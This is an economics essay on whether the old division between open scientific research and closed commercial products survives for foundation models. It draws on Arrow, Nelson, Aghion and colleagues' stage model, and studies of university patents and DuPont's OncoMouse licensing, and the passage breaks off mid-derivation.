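# Open research and closed products: whether the division holds for foundation models

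## Open science, private technology and the trained model

For most of the twentieth century, scientific findings and commercial products came under different rules. Researchers published their findings so that anyone could check them and build on them, and credit went to whoever published first. Economists call this open science. Companies protected their products with patents, copyright or secrecy and earned money by selling them. The same person could do both kinds of work, but people could usually tell a published finding, such as a chemical reaction, from a commercial product, such as a drug made with it.

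A foundation model makes open science and private technology hard to tell apart. Foundation models are large AI models that companies and laboratories train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, such as the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Researchers need the weights to study the model fully, and customers pay for what the same weights do. A company therefore cannot publish the weights that outsiders need to check its findings without also giving its product to competitors.

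Biologists faced a version of this problem with patented laboratory mice, and programmers faced another with source code. Whether the old division between open research and closed products can hold for AI depends a good deal on why it existed. Economists have done most of the work on why it did.

### Why markets underfund research

Discussions of open science and private technology usually start with Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), which makes a similar argument about invention in general.

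Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and once they know it they have no reason to pay. The first customer can also copy it and undersell the seller. Economists use the word appropriability for how far the maker of an innovation can keep others from copying it and so keep the profit, and Arrow thought it would always be low for research. Patents help only in part, because no patent office could keep track of everyone who benefits from a discovery. If someone finds that a metal resists high heat, for example, then in principle everybody who later uses the metal for that reason owes the discoverer something. So does the chemist who hears of the discovery and tests related metals, and so does anyone who profits from what that chemist finds.

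Even a perfect patent would not solve a further problem. Information costs almost nothing to reuse, so it does the most good when it is free to everyone, but then nobody earns back the cost of finding it. Research is also risky, and nobody sells insurance against a failed experiment, because an insured inventor would have less reason to make it work. Arrow concluded that a free market will spend too little on research, especially on basic research, whose output serves only as an input to other people's research. He wanted the government, or another body not governed by profit and loss, to pay for it.

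As Nelson's paper pointed out, basic research often turns up something nobody was looking for. His example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of chicken cholera and found that a fresh dose later did them no harm. A company with many products is much more likely to be able to use such a finding than a company with one, so the firms that pay for basic research tend to be diversified. Nelson still preferred universities for the work. *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (Nelson, 2006) kept that preference because university researchers want to publish and people expect universities to let them. In it, he admitted he had been wrong in 1959 to assume that nobody could patent a basic scientific finding.

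Much of this reasoning is weaker when the research result is a foundation model. Customers adapt such a model to thousands of uses, which makes it a highly diversified product, so the company that trains it can profit from improvements it did not foresee. The company can also sell the model's use without disclosing the information in it. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's computers, an arrangement known as API access. A customer can therefore try the model at length and decide against it without having acquired it, which Arrow's buyer could not do. A rival can still train its own model on the answers, but appropriability is far higher than Arrow supposed for research in general. The case for public money is correspondingly weaker for training a model that will sell, but it remains strong for findings that help everyone and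 that no customer will pay for, such as an explanation of why a model fails.

### The same work under two sets of rules

Nelson and Arrow were concerned with who pays for research, whereas Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, asked what separates science from technology. They found each of the usual answers deficient (that science is more general, more abstract, less practical or publicly funded) and settled on disclosure. Members of the scientific community hurry to make new information public, while members of the technological community want the income that a discovery can bring its owner, which usually means withholding it. On this view, the same experiment can be science or technology, depending on which community does it.

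The definition classes a government weapons laboratory as technology, although taxpayers fund it, because it keeps its findings secret (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996, *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*). By the same logic, a company laboratory is doing science when it publishes a piece of work in full. David (2001), in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, saw little if any difference in method between university scientists and people with the same training in corporate laboratories.

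David also stressed how recent the norm of openness is. Medieval and Renaissance investigators of nature, especially alchemists, mostly kept their findings secret, and craftsmen guarded their recipes. Openness took hold in western Europe only in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and David traced it to the rulers who paid for the work. As mathematics became more important, princes found it harder to judge the abilities of the mathematicians at their courts. They could rely instead on a mathematician's reputation among other experts, which he could earn only by showing them his results.

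The priority rule sustains open science by giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first and little to the runner-up. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explained the rule by noting that a university can see whether a scientist comes to work and teaches, but not how hard or how well she thinks, so any further reward has to depend on results. A paper that exactly repeats an earlier one earns its author almost nothing, whereas a second miner is paid about as much for a ton of coal as the first. Paying scientists only for being first would leave many able people with no income for years, so universities pay a fixed salary, mostly for teaching, with promotion, prizes and standing among colleagues as additional rewards.

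The priority rule also rewards disclosure, because a scientist must show what she found to claim that she was first. Others can then test the result. This fit between the reward and the duty to publish is a central result of Dasgupta and David's theory, which they developed most fully in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). But scientists still withhold partial results, as Barba Navaretti and colleagues observed, for fear that a rival will use them to reach the larger result first. They also skimp on documenting the data they share.

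The limits matter more in AI, because researchers can get credit for being first with a paper on a new model even if it leaves out what another group would need to train the model themselves. The norm David described covers methods as well as findings. Scientists distrust a result when its author will not say how she got it, and David compared such results to magic.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues gave several reasons for a society to keep both systems, even though both produce knowledge. A single institution with a single aim would favor some kinds of project and neglect others. The two systems also suit different risks. Something like a fixed fee works best where success depends heavily on luck or the researcher cannot bear much risk; otherwise it is better to let the researcher keep most of what the work earns. Their remaining reason fits AI poorly. Some knowledge is hard for anyone to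 own, and a discoverer who could not have profited from secrecy loses nothing by publishing. Where knowledge is easy to own, they warned, urging people to disclose it will not help. Model weights are easy to own because they sit in files on a company's computers, and nobody outside can work them out by reading a paper.

### Results with two uses

If disclosure rules divide open science from private technology, someone must decide which rules apply to each result. That is easy when a result has only scientific or only commercial value, but many have both, as the political scientist Donald Stokes pointed out in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a practical use in view. He used the physicist Niels Bohr as his example of seeking only understanding and the inventor Thomas Edison as his example of seeking only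 use. Louis Pasteur sought both, and his studies of microbes laid the groundwork for the germ theory of disease while helping doctors and farmers fight rabies and cholera.

Nelson came to think that most modern research, including university research, is in fields like Pasteur's, and he listed computer science, oncology and materials science among them. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, coined "dual knowledge" for a single discovery that contributes to science and has commercial value; "dual-purpose result" means the same thing here. They pointed out that the discoverer can publish such a result, patent it, or do both, and they measured what happens to the paper when she does both.

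A patent falls between open science and private technology. Its owner controls who may use the invention but has to describe it publicly to get the patent, so others can read about the invention even when they may not use it. AI companies protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret, which doesn't require them to describe anything.

Foundation models also differ from the transistor, whose history Nelson studied, in how hard they are for other laboratories to reproduce and study. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the theory to explain why, and that theoretical work won him a Nobel Prize. Engineers can likewise build foundation models, but nobody can yet explain in detail why a given set of weights behaves as it does. A competent laboratory could build a transistor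 from a published description and study it. Published descriptions of large models are seldom full enough for this, and few laboratories could afford the computing power even if they were.

### Who should do the early work

Arrow's argument calls for a subsidy, but a government could pay it to a company rather than a university. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, gave a reason to fund universities that holds even when a firm can own every idea perfectly. Their model therefore suits AI, where owning the result is not the main difficulty. They weigh the freedom of university scientists to choose their own projects against the focus a firm gains by directing its scientists' work.

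A line of research passes through several stages, and it pays only if every stage succeeds. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, restated the model with two stages, which are enough to see how it works. At each stage one scientist can take either the practical route, which may carry the project forward, or another route that interests her more and does nothing for it. The symbols are these:

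- *V* is the value of the finished product.
- *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds if the scientist takes the practical route.
- *α* is the chance that she would pick the practical route of her own accord.
- *w* is the wage she accepts when she is free to choose.
- *z* is her cost of lost freedom, the sum that would make up to her for doing the work she likes less.

The scientist learns which route she prefers only after she has seen the idea, so no contract can settle the choice beforehand. In a university she earns *w* and chooses her own route, and the project advances with probability *αp*. In a firm the owner always orders the practical route, and the project advances with probability *p*. She knows that in a firm she will have to do work she dislikes with probability 1 − *α*, so she asks for a wage of *w* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

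At the last stage, the project is worth *pV* − *w* − (1 − *α*)*z* in a firm and *αpV* − *w* in a university. The difference is (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*), so the firm does better when *pV* is greater than *z*. At an earlier stage, success only moves the project to the next stage, so the value of that stage, Π, replaces *V*, and the firm does better when *p*Π is greater than *z*. Π is smaller at earlier stages, so if the university has the advantage at one stage, it also has it at every stage before that. Considering only wages and control, early work therefore belongs in universities and late work in firms.

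If *V* = 200, *p* = 0.3, *α* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and *z* = 20, the firm has to pay 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. At the last stage the firm gets 0.3 × 200 − 11 = 49 and the university gets 0.15 × 200 − 1 = 29, so the last stage goes to the firm. A successful first stage is therefore worth 49. From the first stage, the firm would make 0.3 × 49 − 11 = 3.7 and the university 0.15 × 49 − 1 = 6.35, so that stage stays academic. This matches the result of the test, since 0.3 × 49 = 14.7 is less than 20.

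A firm would still want the first stage, because it would make a profit of 3.7. Aghion and colleagues worried that a university office selling each idea to the first bidder would sell too early. In the two-stage example, an early sale doubles the chance of a finished product from 4.5 to 9 percent but still wastes money on wages. The harm is clearer when the number of scientists can vary. In Aghion and colleagues' own eight-stage example, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and gives a 7.8 percent chance of success. Selling after the first stage cuts the chance to 4.4 percent, because scientists are expensive for the firm that buys the idea, so it hires only about two.

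They then considered the case where the scientist's other route leads to a new line of research. A firm that owns an idea with one use close to market and a more basic use far from it may assign all its researchers to the first and drop the second, even when the second would be worth more if pursued at university wages. Academics who are free to follow their interests will make some progress on both. A foundation model has unusually many possible next steps, so on this argument exclusive control does more harm for a model than for a drug.

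The model's weak point is the wage gap. In the worked example the firm pays eleven times the academic wage, which is absurd as a description of real salaries. Aghion and colleagues cite job offers to new PhDs in biology, where the gap is 20 to 30 percent. They also show that a university can sustain a project one stage earlier than a firm only if *αz* is greater than *w*. With a 25 percent premium, *α* must be above 0.8, meaning that scientists left to themselves would choose the practical route more than four times in five. They argue that job offers understate the gap, because scientists whom no salary would tempt into industry never show up in the data and because firms must also pay the supervisors who direct the work. Both points are fair, but neither shows how large the gap is. The model gives a good reason to expect early work to stay academic, but it is a poor guide to the stage at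 which research moves to firms.

The model of Aghion and colleagues also assumes that nothing earns money before the last stage. That assumption fails for a foundation model, because the thing researchers want to study can go on sale the day it is finished. The following example adds early sales, which Aghion and colleagues do not consider. Suppose a successful first stage yields something that sells at once for *S*, as well as the chance to go on to the second stage. Success at the first stage is then worth 49 + *S*. The firm does better than the university when 0.3 × (49 + *S*) is greater than 20, which happens once *S* passes about 17.7. At *S* = 30 the firm gets 0.3 × 79 − 11 = 12.7 and the university gets 0.15 × 79 − 1 = 10.85. The work moves into the firm only because the early result can be sold, since the research is no easier than before and the scientists value their freedom as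 much as they did.

In those calculations, the university also collects *S*. A university that published its result and earned nothing from it would fall behind much sooner, at an *S* of about 8.8. Arrow would have pointed out that the public might gain more from the free version, but that gain would not help the university pay for computers.

The model also omits the cost of computing, since it counts only wages. If the first stage also needs 11 units' worth of computing, then at *S* = 30 the firm still gains 1.7 but the university loses 0.15. Adding the same cost to both doesn't change their ranking, but it can push the university out.

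Aghion and colleagues tie openness to where the work takes place. They assume that a university publishes whatever it does not sell and that a firm keeps secret any idea it buys. In practice, firms can choose how much to disclose. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) started from evidence that scientists value open science and studied the resulting tension with their employers, who may lose by it. A company that wants good researchers may have to let them publish something, which raises the question of what AI companies let their researchers publish.

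### The parts of a model

People speak of publishing or withholding "the model", and by that they may mean any of several things.

| Part | What it is | Finding or product |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of the model, how its makers tested it and what they found | Finding |
| Code | The programs that train the model and run it | Both, mostly finding |
| Data | The text, images and other material the model learns from | Both |
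| Training recipe | The data choices, methods and settings needed to produce the weights again | Both |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Both |
| Service | Access to the running model over the internet | Product |

The paper and the service fit the old division between open research and closed products. A company can publish one and sell the other, as OpenAI did in 2020 with its language model GPT-3. The data and code behind a model are harder to place. Data is expensive to collect and clean, and some of it belongs to other people, but researchers need to see it to find out whether a model reasoned out an answer or had already seen it in training. Code is easier to release, since it is of little use to a competitor without data and computing power.

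The recipe corresponds to the methods section of a traditional scientific paper. It is also the part that a rival with plenty of computing power would most like to read, because it can spare the rival months of failed experiments. A rival who downloads the weights, by contrast, gets the whole product at once but learns rather little about how to make the next one. Like information as Arrow described it, weights cost almost nothing to copy, but each use of them takes computing power. A company that has released them cannot take them back.

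So a model's recipe and weights can be released separately. A model has open weights when anyone may download the weights, usually without the training data or the full recipe. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code. Releasing weights without a recipe reverses the old arrangement, because the maker gives away the product and keeps the method. Murray, Aghion and colleagues define openness as access to other researchers' ideas or materials, and this kind of release supplies the materials without most of the ideas. Publishing a detailed paper without the weights shares the method but not the product, which is much closer to what a chemist or an engineer would consider normal.

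### What would count as survival

For any dual-purpose result, whether a mouse, a program or a model, one needs to know whether the finding stayed public, who could use the object, and how its maker earned money. One answer does not determine the others. A finding may be published while a license keeps most laboratories from using the object it describes, and a maker may give the object to everyone and earn money from something else.

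The division holds where the finding is public and the product is private. The finding must be public in Dasgupta and David's sense, meaning that other researchers can check it and build on it. A report that gives a model's test scores but leaves out how its makers trained it does not meet that standard. Access through a service meets it in part, because outsiders can test whether a model behaves as its maker claims but cannot see why, or confirm that a particular change in training made the difference. A product can be private even if its maker releases the weights, as long as the maker keeps something that others cannot easily copy and that customers will pay for.

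The division between open research and closed products can fail through secrecy. A company that cannot describe a finding without giving away its product keeps the finding secret, because the sales are worth more to it than the credit for being first. This makes Aghion and colleagues' concern about early privatization more serious than they suggested, since other laboratories cannot build on work they have never heard about, or even avoid repeating it.

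The division between open research and closed products can also fail when a model's maker publishes the finding and gives away the product with it. Science benefits while this lasts, but the maker still has to pay for the next model. A company can do so if it owns a complementary asset, meaning something else that people need in order to profit from the model, such as computing power, a large customer base or a way of reaching customers. A university or a charity has no such asset and needs a subsidy, as Nelson and Arrow argued for basic research, and that subsidy must now cover the computers as well.

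## University patents from 1980 to 2018

University biologists were producing results useful to both science and industry long before AI companies were, and for years they mostly published them without patenting them. From the 1970s onward, American universities increasingly did both, so anyone could learn how a discovery worked while companies paid to use it. Economists now have several decades of data on how this affected research.

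### What changed in 1980

Two decisions in 1980 made patenting much more attractive to universities. In June the Supreme Court ruled in Diamond v. Chakrabarty, by five votes to four, that being alive did not bar a patent on something a person had made. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, had altered a bacterium so that it could break down crude oil, and the Patent Office had refused to patent the bacterium itself because it was alive.

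In December 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which lets universities own inventions that their employees make with federal money. Before the Act, a university usually had to negotiate ownership with the funding agency case by case. In return, universities must file for patents, try to get companies to develop the inventions, and share the royalties with the inventors. The Act covers much university research. *Striking the Balance* (Reinmuth, 2025) puts the federal share of university science and engineering funding at about 60 percent between 1990 and 2017.

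It is less clear how much patenting the Act caused. American universities patented about five times as much in 1999 as in 1980, but the increase began before the Act, and Hvide and Jones (2016), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, point out that there is no evidence of a break in the trend when it passed. Biology was also becoming more commercially promising, and the Chakrabarty ruling had widened what biologists could patent.

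One discovery could now easily yield both a scientific paper and a patent, which Murray and Stern call a patent-paper pair. In one of their examples, biologists at MIT altered the bacterium *E. coli* to produce a useful polymer and found a way to control the size of the polymer's molecules. In a 1997 paper, they explained that the amount of a particular enzyme in the cell largely determines the size. Their 1998 patent covered the same work as a manufacturing method.

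Not every discovery of this kind was patented. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein, in Cambridge, England, published a way to produce large quantities of a single antibody, for which they later won a Nobel Prize. When they submitted the paper, they also sent it to their funder, the Medical Research Council, and proposed a patent. The reply was that it was difficult to identify "any immediate practical applications," even if publication had not already ruled out a patent. Antibodies of this kind later became one of the most lucrative classes of drugs.

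### The gene-splicing license

The most famous patent-paper pair dates from before either decision. In November 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and two colleagues published a method for moving genes between organisms. They cut open a small ring of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, inserted another piece of DNA into the gap, and put the ring back into a bacterium, which copied the new gene as it multiplied. Many other biologists repeated the method by following the paper.

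Stanford's licensing office took an interest only after the paper was published. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and Stanford applied in November 1974, about a week before that deadline. Most other countries allow no such delay, so the two universities had no rights abroad. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded part of the work, had to agree that Stanford could own the invention. The Patent Office granted the first patent in December 1980.

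Stanford handled the licensing for both universities and offered a license to any company that wanted one. A company paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year after that, plus a royalty of 0.5 to 1 percent on sales of finished products. University researchers paid nothing. Seventy-three companies had signed by the end of 1981, and 468 had signed by the time the patents expired in 1997. The universities collected about $255 million, or roughly half a million dollars per company.

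The Cohen-Boyer license probably worked in large part because of its low price, since challenging the patent in court would have cost a company far more than the $10,000 annual fee. Stanford made the license available to any company and gave nobody exclusive rights, so no licensee could use the patent to shut out competitors. The finding was public seven years before the patent existed, and the owners still earned a great deal. But people remember this license because it went so well, and universities are free to license their patents on much worse terms. A larger sample is needed to show how patents usually affect research.

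### What happens to a paper after the patent

Critics of academic patenting fear that scientists will avoid building on patented work. Some also make the anticommons argument, that when research inputs have many separate owners, those owners can together block a project. Murray and Stern tested whether scientists cite a paper less once a patent covers its contents.

Murray and Stern took all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and looked for American patents on the same work by comparing the article abstracts with the patents. By October 2003, 169 of the articles had a patent and 171 did not. Murray and Stern used the 171 as a control group, assuming that the researchers could have sought patents on that work too. To check this, they gave 34 of the 171 abstracts to a patent attorney, who judged that 27 clearly described something patentable.

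Comparing patented papers with unpatented ones could be misleading, because scientists may be more likely to patent their best work. Murray and Stern avoided this problem by using the delay between a paper's publication and the grant of its patent, which averaged a little over three years in their sample. Until the grant, the future owner could not sue anyone for using the discovery, and many readers did not know that a patent was coming, because at that time the Patent Office kept applications secret until it granted them. Each patented paper therefore has a period when its contents were free to use and a later period when they were not. The paper's quality is the same in both periods, so it cannot explain a change between them.

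Citations also rise and fall as a paper ages, so the comparison needs a control group. Murray and Stern used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a patented paper gets 12 citations a year before the grant and 9 after it, while unpatented papers of the same age go from 10 to 9. Citations fell to 75 percent of their earlier rate for the patented paper and to 90 percent for the others. The estimated effect of the patent is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, a fall of 17 percent. The actual calculation covers all the papers at once and adjusts separately for each paper, its age and the calendar year.

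In their 2007 journal article, Murray and Stern estimated that citations to a paper fall by about 10 to 20 percent after a patent is granted on its research. Their 2005 working paper put the fall at 9 to 17 percent. In that version, papers whose research was later patented received about 18 percent more citations before the grant than comparable unpatented ones, and the grant eliminated most or all of that lead. The decline grew over time, and by the fourth year after the grant, citations were more than 25 percent below their pre-grant average, although the estimates for individual years are imprecise.

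The fall came mainly from papers whose authors all worked in universities, government or other public institutions. Murray and Stern found no significant change for papers with at least one company author. They suggest that readers expect companies to patent their work and decide at the outset whether to avoid it, but are surprised by university patents. If so, the method misses any harm done by company patents, because it can only detect a change at the date of the grant. The fall was also larger for patents that cited many earlier patents and papers, which fits the anticommons argument. But it was no larger for patents on research tools (objects or methods that other researchers need for their own work), which had worried critics most.

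One weakness is that patented papers might tend to attract attention early and then fade. Murray and Stern tested this by dropping the control group and comparing patented papers with one another, using only differences in how long their patents took to be granted. The estimated fall was still 14 to 17 percent, so early fading is unlikely to explain it.

The meaning of a missing citation is less certain. Murray and Stern interpret their estimates to mean that between one in eleven and one in six researchers who would have built on a paper gave up the project. But some of them may have done the same research and cited a different paper. Surveys have also found that biomedical researchers rarely check whether an experiment would infringe a patent, so it is a little surprising that patents would deter them. *When Ideas Are Not Free* (Murray and Stern, 2007), a separate review, suggested that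 the effect may be indirect, through the agreements that universities require before they share materials. The sample also comes from one leading journal in one field, and journal citations do not show whether a patent led a company to develop a discovery that no one would otherwise have developed.

### When a university licenses the patent

A patent that nobody has licensed may have little effect on other researchers. In *University licensing and the flow of scientific knowledge*, Thompson, Ziedonis and Mowery (2018) therefore used University of California records of inventions, patents and licenses from 1997 to 2007 to compare papers on patented discoveries that the university had licensed with papers on those it had not.

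Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis had too many patents to match to papers by hand, so they used a computer to find papers whose authors were also the inventors on the patent. An earlier draft of their study, *Does University Licensing Facilitate or Restrict the Flow of Knowledge* (2014), describes the matching rule, which required at least three names in common and a publication date within about two years of the patent application. This left 728 of the university's 2,035 patents. When they tested the method on Murray and Stern's patents, it picked the same paper as they had 95 percent of the time. They then paired each licensed paper with an unlicensed one of the same age and field and with a similar citation record.

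In the published study, papers received more citations in the three years after a license, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was different for research tools, which the study identified by whether the university had signed a material transfer agreement, a contract for sending the material to another laboratory. Licensing significantly increased citations for discoveries without such an agreement but reduced them for research tools. The 2014 draft put the reduction at about 30 percent and warned that the sample was small.

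One explanation for the increase is that other scientists take a license as a sign that a subject is promising and move into it. The customers for a research tool are scientists, so a licensee that hopes to sell it to them has a reason to stop the university from giving it away. Because 97 percent of the licenses in the draft's sample were exclusive, the study provides almost no evidence about licenses like Stanford's, which any company could get.

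The study has gaps that could bias its results in either direction. Many scientists exchange materials without a formal agreement, so the study put some research tools in the wrong group, which probably makes the harm look smaller than it was. The data also leave out requests for materials that the owner refused. On the other hand, the draft did not remove self-citations. If a license brings the inventors money for more research, they will cite themselves more often, and the rise in citations will overstate how much others learned.

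### Whether scientists who patent publish less

Murray and Stern measured what other scientists do with a patented result. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*, followed 3,862 academic life scientists between 1968 and 1999. They found that those who patented went on to publish more, although patenting could have taken up their time or given them a reason to keep results secret.

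The sample was drawn at random from people with doctorates in fields that matter to biotechnology, and 473 of them, about 12 percent, had at least one patent. Comparing patenters with other scientists is difficult because the patenters were already more productive. They also tended to apply for patents just after an unusually good year, so comparing a scientist with her own earlier record does not remove the problem.

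Azoulay and colleagues estimated how likely each scientist was to patent in each year, given her recent papers, field, employer and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to scientists whose choice to patent or not was unlikely given those characteristics. For example, a highly productive scientist in a commercial field who never patented counts for more because she is a rare comparison for the many similar scientists who did.

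A plain comparison in the 2006 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues suggests that scientists publish 48 percent more after their first patent. The weighted method lowers this to about 27 percent, and comparing each scientist only with herself gives about 22 percent. Azoulay and colleagues argue that 27 percent is probably too high and 22 percent too low. The quality of the scientists' papers, judged by the journals they appeared in, did not fall.

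The subjects of scientists' papers changed somewhat after a first patent. The share of papers with a company co-author rose by 29 percent, and the words in the titles became more like those in other patenters' titles, by about 9 percent on an index. Azoulay and colleagues, who built the index, did not say whether this was good or bad for science, and it is hard to tell from titles and co-authors alone.

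Reinmuth reached a similar conclusion about output with newer data from Stanford. Among scientists who had reported an invention to the university, she found that those with a license published significantly more than those without one. Ninety percent of the inventors who never had a license still had a patent, so she credits the gain to contact with companies, which can bring research money and new ideas. Comparing inventors with each other is fairer than comparing them with everyone else, but companies may still have picked the inventions of scientists who were about to do well.

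The weighting in Azoulay and colleagues' study has a related limit, because it can only correct for differences that appear in the data. Both studies also count papers without measuring whether a scientist delayed publishing or left out useful details. A study of patenters also can't show how their patents affected other people's research, which is where Murray and Stern found a negative effect. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a scientist can publish more after patenting while each paper whose findings were patented gets somewhat less use.

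### Who holds the rights

Following the example of the Bayh-Dole Act, several European governments decided that universities should own their employees' inventions. In Norway, university researchers had held full rights to their inventions under a rule called the professor's privilege. Parliament unanimously abolished the rule in 2002, and from January 2003 universities owned the inventions and gave researchers a third of the net income. The reform was meant to get universities to set up licensing offices and bring more inventions to market.

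Hvide and Jones compared university researchers with other Norwegians before and after the reform, using patent records and national registers that link nearly every worker and firm in Norway. Start-ups and patents by university researchers both fell by about 50 percent. The start-ups that remained grew less, and the patents received fewer citations.

The fall probably happened because researchers kept much less of what their inventions earned. Income tax in Norway took about half of any profit, so before the reform a researcher kept about 50 kroner of every 100 that an invention earned. Afterward she received 33 and kept about 17, as if the tax on inventions had risen from 50 percent to 83 percent. In return she got help from a licensing office, which typically had about ten employees by 2005. More experienced offices might have done better, so some of the fall could have been temporary.

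Norway's law and Bayh-Dole moved rights in different directions, although the Norwegian result is sometimes taken as evidence against Bayh-Dole. The Norwegian law transferred rights to universities from professors, whereas Bayh-Dole transferred them from the government, so American professors lost nothing comparable. The finding therefore suggests that it matters a lot how much of the reward goes to the person with the idea. That is a separate question from whether the idea is public, since a Norwegian professor could both patent and publish an invention in 2002 and still could in 2004.

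The reform also provides a check on Azoulay and colleagues, because it lowered the reward for patenting for reasons unrelated to individual scientists' talent or recent luck. If patenting took time away from writing papers, researchers should have published more after the reform. Hvide and Jones looked at the same researchers' publications and found no evidence that one activity displaced the other.

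### Why publishing did not destroy the property

University scientists could both publish and sell because a patent already requires a public description detailed enough for someone skilled in the field to reproduce the invention. An inventor who explains the same thing in a paper loses no protection if she applies for the patent in time, which is fairly easy. University licensing offices told Reinmuth that they can prepare an application much faster than a journal can publish a paper, and lawyers have sometimes filed within 48 hours because an inventor had already submitted a manuscript.

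A patent also avoids much of the problem that Arrow saw in selling information to people who already know it. A company that had learned to splice genes from Cohen and Boyer's paper still had to pay Stanford for permission to use the method. The universities wanted everyone to read the paper, since every company that adopted the method was another customer.

However, scientists who read about a patented result in a paper also need permission to use it. American law has no clear exemption for research, so what they may do with the result depends largely on the patent's owner. Stanford charged universities nothing, while DuPont, which held the exclusive license to a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, attached conditions that many biologists found intolerable. Publishing a result and patenting it also works only if the patent can protect the product after everyone has seen how to make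 it, and patents protect a model's weights poorly.

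## Patented mice, genes and other research tools, 1988 to 2019

In April 1988 the US Patent Office granted Harvard University a patent on a mouse, the first US patent on an animal. Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart had inserted a cancer-causing gene into mouse embryos, so that the mice and their descendants readily developed tumors. Cancer researchers wanted the mice so that they could follow a tumor from its beginning and test treatments. The chemical company DuPont, which had paid for part of Leder's research, held the exclusive license and called the animal OncoMouse.

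An engineered mouse is a closer parallel to a foundation model than the gene-splicing method that Stanford licensed. Biologists could learn to splice genes from Cohen and Boyer's paper, but a laboratory that read about an engineered mouse still had to obtain one or make its own. Murray and colleagues estimate that making one from scratch took at least 18 months in the 1990s. Once made, the mice were easy to copy by breeding. Model weights are also expensive to produce, easy to copy and hard to study from a description.

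### DuPont's conditions

By the early 1990s biologists had three main ways of engineering mice, and DuPont controlled two of them. Researchers still used mice with natural mutations, as they had for decades.

| Kind of mouse | Where its trait comes from | Patent | Academic access in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | A natural mutation | None | Open |
| Knock-out | Researchers delete a chosen gene | University of Utah, which never enforced it | Open |
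| Onco | Researchers insert a gene that causes disease, usually cancer | Harvard, with an exclusive license to DuPont | From colleagues or a repository, at some legal risk |
| Cre-lox | Researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues only | DuPont | From colleagues only, at some legal risk |

The repository was the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, a nonprofit that breeds research mice and supplies them at about cost.

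To use an Onco or Cre-lox mouse lawfully, a laboratory had to sign DuPont's license. It had to report to DuPont every year on the progress of its experiments, and it could not freely share mice with colleagues elsewhere. DuPont also claimed reach-through rights, a share of the revenue from any commercial product the research led to. If a university tested a drug on an OncoMouse and a company later sold the drug, DuPont expected to be paid, even though the drug contained nothing DuPont had made.

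DuPont's terms had some commercial logic. A laboratory needs to buy only a few mice and can breed the rest, so DuPont could not earn much by selling the animals one at a time. This is Arrow's problem of the customer who can copy the product, and DuPont's limit on sharing was a way around it. A reach-through claim also costs a university nothing until its research pays off. But a university that signed would give DuPont part of inventions that it had not yet made and that DuPont had not helped to make, and very few signed.

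Some researchers protested by trying to have the patents invalidated, without success, while others swapped mice against their universities' advice. In 1992 Ken Paigen, the Jackson Laboratory's director, announced that it would distribute Onco mice to anyone, with or without a DuPont license. No repository did the same for Cre-lox mice, so researchers had to ask whoever had made one. The makers had put a lot of work into their mice and often wanted to be co-authors on the resulting paper. Scientists were therefore also putting conditions on access, though they asked for credit instead of money.

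Harold Varmus, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), took up the complaint and negotiated with DuPont. They reached an agreement on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and another on Onco mice a year later. DuPont dropped its reach-through claims on academic research and charged no royalty. The Jackson Laboratory could now supply both kinds of mice. Researchers filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

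The agreements covered only internal research at nonprofit institutions, so DuPont could still charge companies. Stanford had divided its customers this way from the start, but DuPont did so only after years of pressure. This division is easy to enforce for a mouse, since a repository knows which institution is ordering.

### What openness costs the first inventor

Such agreements could take money from whoever made the tool and so discourage the next toolmaker. Murray and colleagues included this effect in the two-stage model of a research line described earlier, then added one that works against it.

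As before, *p* is the chance that a stage succeeds, *V* is the value of the finished product and *w* is a researcher's wage. The wage premium for lost freedom is left out here. The new term is *ψ* (psi), the extra reward that openness gives to the second researcher at the expense of the first. *ψ* was low while DuPont claimed a share of every later product, and it rose when DuPont gave up those claims. The second stage is worth *pV* + *ψ* − *w* to the second researcher. The first stage is worth *p*(*pV* − *ψ* − *w*) − *w* to the first researcher, so in this model more openness always leaves the first researcher worse off.

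That formula takes for granted that somebody will continue the work. Often nobody does, because the people with the right skills do not know about the discovery or cannot get hold of it. Murray and colleagues therefore added *A*(*ψ*), the chance that the first discovery finds someone able to carry it forward, and assumed that this chance rises with openness. The value of the first stage becomes

*pA*(*ψ*)(*pV* − *ψ* − *w*) − *w*.

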